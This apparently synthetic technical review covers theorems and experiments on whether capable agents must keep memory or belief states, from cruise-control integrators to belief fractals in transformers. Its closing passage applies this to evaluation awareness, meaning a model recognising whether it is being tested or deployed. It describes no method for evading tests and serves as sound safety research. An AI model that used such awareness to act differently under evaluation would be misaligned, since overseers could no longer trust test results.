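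Cruise control illustrates the idea. If the extra throttle is proportional to the car's speed error, a car on a hill cannot hold its target speed, because zero error would mean zero extra throttle. An integrator solves this by adding up the error over time. When the car reaches its target speed, the error is zero and the sum stops changing, so the controller keeps supplying the throttle the slope requires. The stored sum stays constant as long as the slope does, and in that sense the controller contains a model of the slope.

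Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states the general version for a controller that has to cope with signals from an outside world. Its main assumptions are:

- Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually settles into a set of states in which regulation is perfect and the state of the outside world determines everything else.
- While regulation is perfect, the controller receives no outside signal, so its next state depends only on its present one.
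- The sequence of the controller's states is enough to work out the state of the outside world.

Each state of the outside world therefore has its own controller state, and the controller's states follow one another in the same order. For example, if a disturbance cycles through four values and each requires a different correction, the controller must cycle through at least four states, which takes two bits of memory.

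The result depends heavily on the assumption that the controller receives no signal. A car with a camera could set its throttle from the slope it sees now, without remembering anything. Wonham also gives a version that derives this assumption from robustness, meaning that regulation stays perfect however certain features of the outside world and the machinery vary. That version requires a rich set of possible variations.

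The resulting "model" can also contain very little. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post from the Dovetail research fellowship, notes that one can satisfy the last assumption by treating outside states as identical whenever the controller never responds to the difference between them. The model then covers only differences that already affect the controller. Two clocks that start together also satisfy the conditions as the post states them, if the target is "both show the same time". Each clock is then a model of the other, though neither controls anything.

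*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects this kind of model to belief by showing that one can interpret the controller's state as a set of possibilities for the outside world, which changes as the world does. But this is a very limited form of belief updating, because the controller's observations never change its conclusions.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop most of these assumptions. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment, once in some set of acceptable joint states, never leave it. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany that internal state within the set. Every good regulator has a model in this sense, but an agent with only one internal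 state has a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues use such trivial models to explain why simple artificial creatures can perform tasks with no apparent model. They also stress that the observer attributes the beliefs, and that another observer could attribute different ones.

### Making the future unpredictable

Regulation alone therefore doesn't guarantee a useful memory. Wentworth's repair of the Good Regulator Theorem adds a reason for the agent to remember. The agent receives some data, keeps a summary of it and loses the rest. It then receives more data that determine which decision problem, or "game", it faces, and must choose an action using only the summary and the new data.

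Wentworth assumes that the agent chooses optimally and that its summary contains only the information needed to do so. Wentworth also assumes that the set of games is rich, meaning that whenever two pieces of early data lead to different beliefs about the hidden state, at least one game requires different choices. Under these conditions, the summary corresponds one to one with the belief state.

If two pieces of data lead to different beliefs but the agent keeps the same summary for both, it will choose wrongly in some game after at least one of them. When two pieces of data lead to the same belief, the same choices are best in every game, so separate summaries would waste memory.

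A richer set of games requires more memory in the T-maze where the sign displays its own reliability (60%, 75% or 90%). An agent that only has to turn needs two memory states, one for each colour. Suppose a correct turn earns a reward of 1, but at the junction the agent may be offered a safe reward of 0.7 or 0.8 for not turning. It should accept 0.7 after a 60% sign but not after a 75% sign, and accept 0.8 after a 75% sign but not after a 90% sign. The agent doesn't know in advance which offer it will get, if any, so it has to distinguish all six combinations of colour and reliability, which takes about 2.58 bits instead of one.

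This theorem makes the belief state necessary only for an agent that is exactly optimal and has no spare memory. It does not determine how much an agent that makes occasional mistakes can forget.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) allows the agent to make mistakes. The agent can see the full state of its environment and accepts goals, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent's policy is deterministic, and for every goal with up to n steps, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

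They prove that anyone who knows how such an agent responds to goals can estimate the environment's transition probabilities. Suppose action a in state s leads to state s′ with an unknown probability p. The method gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways, either by having at most k of its next ten attempts at this transition succeed or by having more than k succeed. The agent's first move commits it to one of these. After that, it can do no better than keep returning to s and taking action a.

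If p is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes in ten trials is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. An optimal agent therefore commits to "more than k" when k is two or less and to "at most k" when k is three or more. We can infer from this switch that three successes in ten is typical, so p is about 0.3.

For imperfect agents and longer goals, the error in this estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

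With p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, this error bound is 0.07. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but if it does so for goals of 10,001 steps, p can still be estimated from its choices to within about 0.02. The bound can be too loose to be useful for rare events. With p = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and 101 steps, the error could be almost five times p.

The theorem requires competence at every goal, which real agents rarely have. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, therefore tested agents that had a low average failure rate but could fail completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals, where n is the goal length.

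Richens and colleagues, however, construct an agent that cares only about the next step and is optimal for all next-step goals whatever the value of p, so p cannot be inferred from its choices.

This theorem recovers knowledge of how the environment works, which an agent can hold in fixed weights, not memory of the history. The agent sees the full state, and for the goals in the proof it doesn't even have to count its attempts. A result about memory has to involve something the agent once saw and can no longer see.

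### An agent that does not know where it is

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. For agents that act at random, δ has to be below one half, because otherwise an agent could choose its first move by flipping a coin. That strategy always succeeds at least half as often as the better option and reveals nothing. With p = 0.3, δ = 0.2 and 100 attempts, the error is at most 0.08.

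The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same, which seems to make it a much stronger claim, but the agent in the proof doesn't find its way around. After committing to "at most k" or "more than k", it moves at random. Since every state is reachable from every other, it keeps returning to s and taking action a there, and each attempt succeeds with probability p whether or not the agent knows it is making one. It therefore does as well as an agent that sees everything.

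The agent has to know p to make the right first move, but afterwards it only has to remember that it has made that move. It can achieve the goal without working out where it is. So although the theorem applies to partially observable environments, it doesn't show that an agent must remember anything about its history.

Cifuentes identifies two features of the set-up that make this possible. The goals carry no time limit or penalty for delay, so the agent isn't penalized for moving at random. They also refer to the environment's true states, not to what the agent observes. If all states look the same and the goals refer only to observations, the best policy doesn't depend on p, and nobody could recover p from it. Cifuentes leaves open what one can recover in general when goals refer to observations.

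The paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough in fully observed environments. Suppose an optimal agent has to choose between one success and a run of failures, and the probability of success is p = 0.3. The agent will prefer three failures in a row (probability 0.343) to one success, but not four (probability 0.240). These two choices imply that p is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

### Bets on future observations

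In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) derives a need for memory by having the agent bet on future observations. Each bet is about a test like those in predictive state representations, which specifies a sequence of actions and a set of possible results. The probability that the actions produce one of those results, given the agent's history, is p. The agent bets on whether they will, the actions are then carried out, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly. The bet does not affect the environment.

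The margin m of a bet is the distance between p and one half. The best possible agent always chooses the likelier side, so it succeeds with probability ½ + m. An agent that chooses the other side with probability w succeeds with probability

V = (1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw.

Nayebi measures regret as a fraction of the best achievable result, which gives

regret = 1 − V / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

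The factor c = 4m/(1 + 2m) is the regret of an agent that always takes the wrong side of the bet. If m is 0.4, such an agent succeeds 10% of the time instead of 90%, and c is 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.889. If m is 0.05, c is only 0.18, because the wrong side wins almost as often as the right one.

Low regret therefore limits how often an agent can be wrong about clear cases. Each wrong bet with a margin of at least 0.4 adds at least 0.889 of regret, so if the agent's average regret over many bets is 0.05, such bets can make up at most 0.05/0.889, or 5.6%, of the total. This limit holds even if the agent acts at random or does poorly on some tests.

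Nayebi uses the same identity to prove a version of Richens and colleagues' theorem for average regret. The error bound has one term that shrinks as the number of attempts grows and another, proportional to the average regret, that doesn't. An agent can have low average regret and still answer at random about a few transitions.

Transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each lights a lamp half the time. In one version, a hidden coin flip decides whether the lamp lights, whichever button the agent presses. In another, the second button reverses the result of the flip. Both versions have the same transition probabilities. But if the agent presses the first button and the lamp lights, the second button would also have lit it in the first version and not in the second. Nayebi concludes that competence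 at these tasks doesn't require an agent to know such counterfactuals.

### The cost of forgetting

The memory theorem concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation, so an agent can tell them apart only by using memory. Suppose some test succeeds with probability at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. The right bet is then success after the first history and failure after the second, each with a margin of at least γ.

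An agent that aliases the two histories has the same memory after both, so it bets on success with the same probability q. It is wrong with probability 1 − q after the first history and with probability q after the second. These add up to 1, so on average it takes the wrong side half the time, whatever q is. Its average regret over the pair is therefore at least c/2, where c is the factor for a margin of γ. If the agent aliases only some pairs, or if only some of the tests call for opposite bets, the bound is

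average regret ≥ (c/2) × (share of cases in which the agent aliases the pair and the test calls for opposite bets).

In a T-maze whose sign is right 90% of the time, suppose one history starts with blue, another starts with red, and both end at the junction. The test is to go up and find the reward, which happens with probability 0.9 after blue and 0.1 after red. The margin is 0.4 and c is 0.889, so a memoryless agent has a regret of at least 0.444. Its actual regret equals this bound, because it succeeds half the time when 90% is possible, and 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.444.

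The bound also limits how much a good but imperfect agent can forget. If its regret is 0.1, it can alias at most 0.1/0.444, or 22.5%, of the cases. An agent could reach this limit if the corridors varied in length and it forgot the colour only in the longest 22.5% of them. For signs of other reliabilities, the figures are:

| Sign is right | Margin | c | Regret without memory | Most cases an agent with regret 0.1 can alias |
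|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.500 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.889 | 0.444 | 22.5% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 30% |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 60% |
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.020 | all |

In every row, the agent needs one bit to make the best use of the sign, but the theorem forces it to keep that bit only when forgetting would substantially increase its regret. In the last row, an agent with regret 0.1 could ignore the sign.

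### From the right side to the right probability

A single bet reveals only which side of one half the agent's probability is on. Nayebi proves that this limit can remain even when we know all of an optimal agent's bets. In the example, a hidden coin has landed on a given side with probability r, which is above one half. From the next step onwards, the agent sees either 0 forever or 1 forever, depending on the coin, and its actions make no difference. For every possible test, the best bet is the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, so we couldn't tell from the bets which it was.

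Offering the agent an alternative solves this problem. In a threshold bet, the agent chooses between the test and a lottery that it wins with a known probability λ. It should choose the test if p is greater than λ and the lottery if p is smaller. Suppose we offer ten lotteries, with λ at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An optimal agent for which p is 0.9 will choose the test nine times, and one for which p is 0.6 will choose it six times. The share of choices in favour of the test is thus an estimate of p. (The safe payments at the junction of the T-maze work in the same way.)

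With K evenly spaced thresholds, the mean squared error of this estimate is at most

2 × (average regret) + 1 / (4K²).

With ten thresholds and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises this limit to 0.15, so precise probability estimates require very low regret. With one threshold at one half, the limit is 0.5 even for a perfect agent, which is no better than an ordinary bet.

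An agent can use its history only through its memory, so anything its choices reveal about the history must be in that memory. An agent with low regret on threshold bets about many tests must therefore carry approximate predictions for all of them. Nayebi shows that if the environment has a finite set of core tests whose predictions change by linear rules, one can also recover those rules from the choices of an agent with sufficiently low regret.

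### Hidden regimes and matching memories

Nayebi applies the memory theorem to environments that can be in one of several hidden regimes. The corollary assumes that two histories can end in the same observation but come from different regimes, and that the same test then calls for opposite bets with a margin of at least γ. The share of cases in which an agent aliases such a pair and faces such a test is at most

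2 × (average regret) / c.

Suppose a light at the start shows which of two regimes is in force and then goes out. Pressing the left button earns a reward with probability 0.9 in one regime and 0.1 in the other. If an agent's average regret is 0.02, it can confuse the regimes in at most 4.5% of the cases where the difference matters. (Whether testing and deployment are regimes of this kind depends on whether they call for different actions.)

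Nayebi compares this kind of memory to emotion, because both can influence behaviour across many tasks. The corollary shows only that the agent's memory must differ between regimes when a relevant test arrives. The memory doesn't have to contain one lasting variable that influences everything the agent does. If both regimes call for the same bets, the agent doesn't need to distinguish them.

Another corollary covers tests that fall into separate groups. An agent with low enough regret must keep the distinctions each group requires, though the guarantee is weaker for groups that come up less often. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but the proof doesn't require the agent to store information for different groups in different places.

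A further corollary gives conditions under which two agents must have equivalent memories, meaning that each memory state of one corresponds to exactly one of the other's. Both agents' regret must approach zero on the same tests and histories. Neither agent may distinguish histories that give the same pattern of answers, where the answer to each test is a clear yes, a clear no or too close to call. If two histories give different patterns, some test must have a clear yes after one and a clear no after the other.

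These conditions are demanding. Suppose the T-maze sign can also be grey, which gives no information about the reward. One agent could remember grey as blue and another as red. Neither loses anything, since every bet is equally good after a grey sign, but their memories aren't equivalent. The corollary excludes this case because no test has clear and opposite best bets after grey and blue. It also excludes agents that remember more than they need, though an agent can keep extra information and still have low regret.

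### What low regret leaves open

The memory theorem covers only the distinctions that are tested, weighted by how often they come up. If one test in ten concerns the colour of the 90% sign and an agent gets everything else right, forgetting the colour raises its average regret by only 0.044. An agent with an overall regret of 0.05 could therefore have no memory of the colour. Finding out whether an agent remembers a particular fact requires measuring its regret on tests where that fact matters. It also requires knowing the best achievable result, which in an unfamiliar environment may be as hard to find as the memory demand itself.

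The tests may require different memory from the agent's ordinary task. In the tiger problem, a single bet on which door hides the tiger requires the agent to know only which side is ahead. Threshold bets can require it to know the exact lead, however large. The best policy for earning reward needs an amount of memory between these two, tracking five values. In the T-maze, choosing which way to turn is a bet, so the theorem applies directly to the task.

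A limit on aliasing also doesn't determine the form of the memory. Nayebi defines memory as any function of the history that the agent's choices depend on, so the complete history qualifies. An agent that rereads a full transcript before every action satisfies the theorem as well as one that stores a single bit. A network could store the colour in one unit or spread it over thousands. The theorem gives a number of bits only in special cases. For example, if every pair of histories in a set of eight calls for clear and opposite bets on some test, an agent with no regret needs eight memory states, or three bits.

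The theorem also doesn't cover information that an agent stores in its surroundings. For example, an agent in the T-maze can follow a different wall for each colour. Its observation at the junction then depends on the colour, and the theorem compares only histories that end in the same observation.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent is competent and doesn't explain how it became competent. Bakker's recurrent network, for example, began to fail in T-mazes with corridors longer than 50 squares. The theorem implies that the network remembered the sign whenever it succeeded reliably, but it can't predict the corridor length at which training would stop producing that memory.

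## Do trained networks hold the states the theory predicts?

Theorems about regret show that a competent agent's memory must keep certain distinctions, but they don't establish what form the memory takes or whether training will produce it. To find out, researchers train small networks on processes whose belief states they can calculate exactly, then look for those states inside the networks.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols, or tokens, and learns to predict the next one. At each position, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. For a given input, these numbers are the network's activations.

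A transformer can look back at every token in its window, so it doesn't have to compress the past into a small internal state. Shai and colleagues point out that a recurrent network can predict optimally only if its internal state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. They call this implication "much less obvious" for transformers. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a transformer will hold belief states, and finding them in one is an experimental result.

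### A fractal of beliefs

Their main example is a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step, it keeps its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol that matches its state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

An observer who starts out thinking the three states equally likely and sees the symbol A believes with probability 0.85 that the source is in state A. A second A raises this to 0.97. If the second symbol is B instead, the probabilities become 0.36 for state A, 0.59 for B and 0.05 for C. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. Each new symbol squeezes the set of possible beliefs towards one corner, so the set contains three smaller, distorted copies of itself, each of which contains three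 more. The set is a fractal with infinitely many points, as is typical when observations never fully reveal the state.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 64 numbers per position to predict the next symbol. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 activations that came closest to the three probabilities in the correct belief. Plotted in the triangle, these sums reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also reproduced it for the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

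Mess3 is a weak test of memory, however, because its beliefs and its next-symbol probabilities carry the same information. The chance that the next symbol is A is always 0.114 + 0.659 × (the belief in state A). A network that computed only the next-symbol probabilities would therefore also represent the beliefs.

The stronger evidence comes from the source that emits two coin flips and then a symbol indicating whether they matched. Three of its five causal states predict the next symbol equally well, as a toss-up, but they differ in what they predict after that. The trained transformer kept them apart. The geometry of the readouts matched the geometry of the beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the geometry of the next-symbol predictions. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains, so 1 is perfect.)

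For this source, Shai and colleagues found the full set of beliefs only when they combined the activations from all the layers, perhaps because the last layer just has to produce the next prediction. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the coin-flip task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear form isn't inevitable.

### How attention builds a belief

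Bayes' rule processes a sequence one symbol at a time, whereas attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier positions, takes a weighted sum over those positions all at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 adapts Bayesian updating to this weighted sum.

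They found two different fractals. The one that appears after attention is not the correct set of beliefs. It fits a simpler calculation, which starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each token:

estimate = average belief + Σ (belief given that token alone − average belief).

The correction for a token shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x at each later step, where x is the chance of moving to each other state. If x is 0.15 and the source emits the symbol matching its current state 60% of the time, an A raises the estimate for state A by 0.267, and this correction shrinks to 0.147 after one step and 0.081 after two. After two As, the estimate is 0.75, close to the correct 0.73. After a long run of As, the estimate approaches 0.93 while the correct belief approaches 0.82. The estimate is too high because the corrections are added as if each A were independent evidence.

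The next part of the network processes each position separately and warps these estimates into approximately the correct beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues derive the attention weights from the theory, but they describe the warping without deriving it.

The theory also predicts when this design will fail. If x is above one third, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a token that suggests state A now counts against state A one step later, but attention weights can't be negative. As expected, a transformer with a single attention unit, or head, formed an incomplete set of beliefs and made worse predictions, while one with two heads matched the theory. The fit was closest when the source emitted its matching symbol between 20% and 60% of the time, and gradually worsened outside that range.

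### Separate parts in separate directions

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer tracks the parts of an environment jointly or one by one. They ran five processes side by side, three of them versions of Mess3, and gave each combination of outputs its own token. The network received only the resulting 432 unrelated-looking tokens, with no indication that there were five processes.

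The state of each of the five parts is described by three probabilities, two of which can vary freely. Tracking the parts jointly would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately would take 5 × 2 = 10. The separate description loses nothing when the parts are independent, or become independent once the tokens are known, because multiplying the parts' probabilities gives the joint ones.

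Capturing 95% of the variation in the trained transformer's activations took 11 dimensions, close to the 10 predicted for a factored representation and far below the 135 predicted for a joint one. Before training, it took about 100. The result was similar in a wider network with 480 numbers per position, which had ample room for the joint representation. The dimensions of the separate parts added up to 14, compared with 12 for all the parts together, so the parts occupied nearly perpendicular directions.

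There were exceptions. When the experimenters replaced some tokens with random ones, beliefs about different parts became correlated, because an observer couldn't tell which tokens were genuine. A factored representation then loses information. The transformer still stayed close to such a representation when 20% of tokens were replaced, but with more noise it eventually used more dimensions. Recurrent networks followed the pattern only partly. Small ones needed about ten dimensions, but the variation spread across more dimensions in larger ones and in LSTMs of more modest size.

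In all these processes, the state of each part corresponds one to one with its next-symbol probabilities, as in Mess3. The experiments therefore show how a transformer arranges its predictions, but they don't test whether it keeps distinctions that affect only symbols after the next one.

### A hidden variable in natural-looking text

Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary language, so nobody can calculate what a reader should believe about them. Shai and colleagues (2024) add that these beliefs would have more dimensions than a transformer's residual stream, so a network could represent them only in compressed form.

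*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) adds one known variable to generated text to supply the missing answer key. A language model, Gemma-2-2B, writes documents while Jerpelea pushes its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The directions correspond to eight unrelated features that the model already has, and they are arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stays the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to one of its two neighbours, so it lasts about 20 tokens on average.

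An optimal observer who knows the ring and the writer's exact token probabilities can calculate a belief over the eight states, and its best guess about the active state is right 76.2% of the time. Jerpelea trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on about 102 million tokens of this text and fitted a linear readout from each layer's activations to the observer's beliefs. In the best layer, the R² was 0.49 and the readout's best guess was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

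Two control networks help explain these figures. One was trained on text written without any pushing. Its readout had a low R² but still predicted the state better than chance, because the eight features also occur in ordinary text. The other was trained on text with the same eight directions, but the state could jump to any of the other seven, not only to neighbours. On the ring documents, its readout had an R² of 0.41 and predicted the state correctly 52% of the time.

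Most of the main network's success therefore doesn't depend on having learned the ring. A network that recognises the features can often identify the active one from recent words. Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference of 0.08 in R² to learning which states follow which. In support of this, the difference disappeared on the tokens before the first switch in each document, where that information doesn't help.

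Jerpelea also tested whether the network arranged the eight states themselves in a ring. The average activations for each state did form a ring in the right order, but this result is misleading. Just after a switch, the activations may still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this alone would pull neighbouring averages together.

Using only tokens before the first switch removes this effect. The ring was then no longer the most prominent pattern, but a circle in the correct order still explained 38% of the variation among the eight points. The correct order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders, whereas in both control networks it did not fit unusually well. The ring reflects knowledge of how the variable behaves, which is stored in the network's weights, while the belief is a running record of the current document.

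### Reading out a belief and changing it

A regression can find beliefs in a network's activations even if the network never uses them. It can also find them in an untrained network, because random connections still mix recent tokens into the activations, and the regression can learn how to weight those tokens.

X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained transformers on sources with four hidden states whose symbols revealed the state easily, moderately or hardly at all. Linear readouts had an R² of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777 respectively. But readouts from an untrained transformer were about as accurate, and a plain list of the last four tokens did as well or better. For these sources, a good readout is therefore no evidence that training produced a belief. (The Mess3 result of 2024 is less vulnerable to this objection, because the readout became more accurate as training went on.)

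Changing the activations gives better evidence. X sorted them into four groups, matched each group to a hidden state, and replaced an activation in one sequence with an activation from another sequence. Replacements from a different group changed the output more than replacements from the same group. The extra change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.227 for the easy source, 0.072 for the moderate one and 0.002 for the hard one. Some decline is expected because hidden states that emit nearly the same symbols barely affect any prediction. The replacements also changed everything else the activation contained, so they don't isolate the effect of the belief.

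Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, made a narrower change in the very network that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3 in 2024. They took a readout and made the smallest change to the activations that would shift it to a chosen belief. They then compared the network's next-symbol probabilities with the ones that this belief implies. The mean squared errors were:

| How they found the directions | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after the change |
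|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Training the directions for their effect on the output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression, the method of the 2024 study, read the belief most accurately but found directions that the network hardly uses. To see why, consider a set of uncorrelated directions in the activations. The weight that regression gives to each is

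weight = covariance with the belief / (variance of the direction + penalty).

Without a penalty, a direction whose variance and covariance are both 0.00000001 gets the same weight as one where both are 1. Moving the readout by a given amount then takes only a tiny change in the activations, along a direction that barely affects the output. A penalty suppresses such directions. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the best results when they changed the activations, so a penalty chosen only for accurate reading might do worse.

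These results show that the 2024 network's activations contain a belief that affects its output in the right way. But Emneby and colleagues changed the activations at the last point before the output, and in Mess3 the belief is equivalent to the next-symbol probabilities. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the network uses a belief at one position to work out the belief at a later one.

They found the same contrast in Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, when they tried to alter the birth year it associated with a person. Changing the direction from ordinary regression had no effect, while changing the one from the penalised version roughly halved the error. This shows that the problem also arises in models of natural language, but a birth year is a fixed fact about a person, not a belief that the model updates as it reads.

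### Recurrent agents trained by reward

An agent trained by reward doesn't have to predict its observations, so it might remember much less than the belief state contains. In an early study, *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained five kinds of recurrent network on T-mazes and estimated the mutual information between each network's internal state and the correct belief.

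This information rose during training, along with the reward. In a maze with a 50-step corridor, the best agents reached about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

That is far more than the one bit needed to turn correctly. The belief in this maze includes the agent's position as well as the reward's, which makes 102 possible cases, or log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The agent doesn't need its position to choose a turn, but the training method required more memory than the task because these networks learned by estimating future reward with a discount factor of 0.98. A reward of 4 at the junction is worth only about 1.46 at the start of the corridor, so an accurate estimate depends on the distance still to go.

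Lambrechts and colleagues also tested whether agents discard what they don't need, by adding variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the networks' information about the relevant variables rose and their information about the irrelevant ones fell, though not to zero. With four irrelevant variables, the networks still held more information about the irrelevant variables than about the relevant ones, partly because there was more to know about them. Some of this information came from the latest observation, so the networks didn't have to remember it.

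In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) found that spare capacity affects how much information a network keeps. Their recurrent networks learned to predict rewards in tasks based on experiments with mice. In one task, a drink came 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after a smell in 90% of trials and did not come in the rest. The correct belief covered 25 hidden states, but the networks only had to output one number, the expected future reward.

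A linear readout from networks with 50 units explained 67% of the variation in the beliefs for this task, up from 41% before training. Networks with only two units predicted reward just as well, but their activity revealed much less about the beliefs. Estimating reward therefore didn't require representing the full belief, although larger networks came closer to doing so.

The timing of the networks' activity distinguished trained from untrained networks more reliably than the readouts did, because some networks with random, untrained connections also gave accurate readouts of both beliefs and reward. After a smell, a correct belief should include the possibility of a drink for up to 14 time steps and then return to its resting state. After a drink, it should return sooner, at about 10 steps. Every trained network stayed active longer after a smell than after a drink, as correct beliefs would,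 while the untrained ones did not.

*Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs* (2019) argues that reward is generally too weak a signal to teach a network a full belief. The results of Lambrechts and Hennig are compatible with this, because agents need only the part of the belief that affects their reward. Some recent designs build in beliefs instead of relying on reward to produce them. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a recurrent agent whose internal state has two sets of numbers, one for its estimate of the situation and one for its uncertainty.

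Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, explain why even very simple recurrent networks can hold a belief. In a linear recurrent network, the new internal state is a weighted sum of the old one plus a term for the latest input. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, but taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. If each hidden state always leads to one particular next state, and no two lead to the same one, then, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the belief,

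new log-belief = P × old log-belief + log(likelihood of the observation),

where P moves each entry to the state that comes next. For example, while an agent in the tiger problem keeps listening, the tiger stays put and P changes nothing. Each sound adds or subtracts 1.73 from the logarithm of the odds, so the agent can track its belief by adding up the sounds.

If transitions are random, the exact update requires the logarithm of a sum, which a linear memory can't generally reproduce. Zhao and colleagues prove that a gradually fading linear memory can still identify the hidden state well when transitions are nearly deterministic. If the randomness in the transitions has size ε, the error rate shrinks in proportion to ε log(1/ε), as fast as for the best possible method. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore cuts the error rate by a factor of about 6.7. The proof shows that suitable weights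 exist but doesn't show that training will find them, although this kind of memory also worked well for an agent in a small game.

### Changing what an agent believes or plans

An agent's memory may contain information about beliefs that the agent doesn't act on. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) tested this in agents that sometimes ignored what they had just observed. Correcting the agents' beliefs by hand to match the true state of the environment markedly raised success rates, both for agents trained on examples and for those trained by reward. The agents could therefore act well on a correct belief but had failed to update their own. The test covered only cases of ignored observations, so it doesn't show how often beliefs guide the agents' actions in general.

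*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar test of plans. The agent pushes boxes to targets, and a simple readout from its recurrent memory shows the route it plans to take. Intervening on the agent made it plan and follow a longer route than necessary. This is good evidence that the agent uses the plan in its memory, but the plan is about the agent's own future actions, not a hidden state.

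The contents of an agent's activations can also change while it deliberates. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that moves through a grid. Before the model reasoned about its next move, its activations contained a rough map with its own position and the goal. Afterwards, they contained less about the map and more about the next action. The model could see the whole grid at every step, so it could rebuild the map each time and didn't need to remember it. A readout from a single moment can therefore miss information that the agent has or can easily recover.

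### When the states appear in training

To predict when a system will acquire a memory, we need to know when the relevant states form during training, but few experiments have tracked this. In the 2024 study of Mess3, the fractal emerged gradually during training, and the readouts became more accurate as predictions improved.

In the experiments on factored representations, the activations first collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every level of noise. They expanded to represent the correlations between parts only later, and only when there was enough noise. With 20% noise, they stayed near the factored form throughout training, even though an optimal predictor would track those correlations. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in tendency to factor. Whatever the cause, a distinction that optimal prediction requires may appear late, or not at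 all, if it improves predictions only slightly.

An agent's performance is also an unreliable guide to when its memory stops changing. In Lambrechts and colleagues' T-maze experiments, the networks kept gaining relevant information and losing irrelevant information long after they had reached the best policy.

These experiments show when states formed in particular small networks, but they don't provide a rule for predicting when states will form from the environment's memory demand. In 2024, Shai and colleagues suggested that rate-distortion theory, which describes what a limited memory should keep, could predict how the pattern of beliefs develops during training. They did not test the idea.

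## Can memory demand predict when a system will track its own situation?

Situational awareness is a system's use of information about what it is and what circumstances it is in. One form that matters for safety testing is evaluation awareness. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* defines it as a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than deployed.

The two parts of situational awareness place different demands on memory. A system's identity stays the same between sessions, so a language model can store the fact that it is a language model in its weights and needs no record of the history. Its circumstances vary, because a session may be a test or real work, and the servers it connects to may be real or simulated. In the theory's terms, whether the session is a test and whether the servers are real are hidden states, like the location of the reward in the T-maze.

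### When the theory calls for a lasting variable

The theory predicts that a competent agent will carry a variable for its situation under three conditions:

- Its observations carry evidence about the situation.
- The evidence comes earlier than its use, and is out of view by then.
- The best prediction or action depends on the situation.

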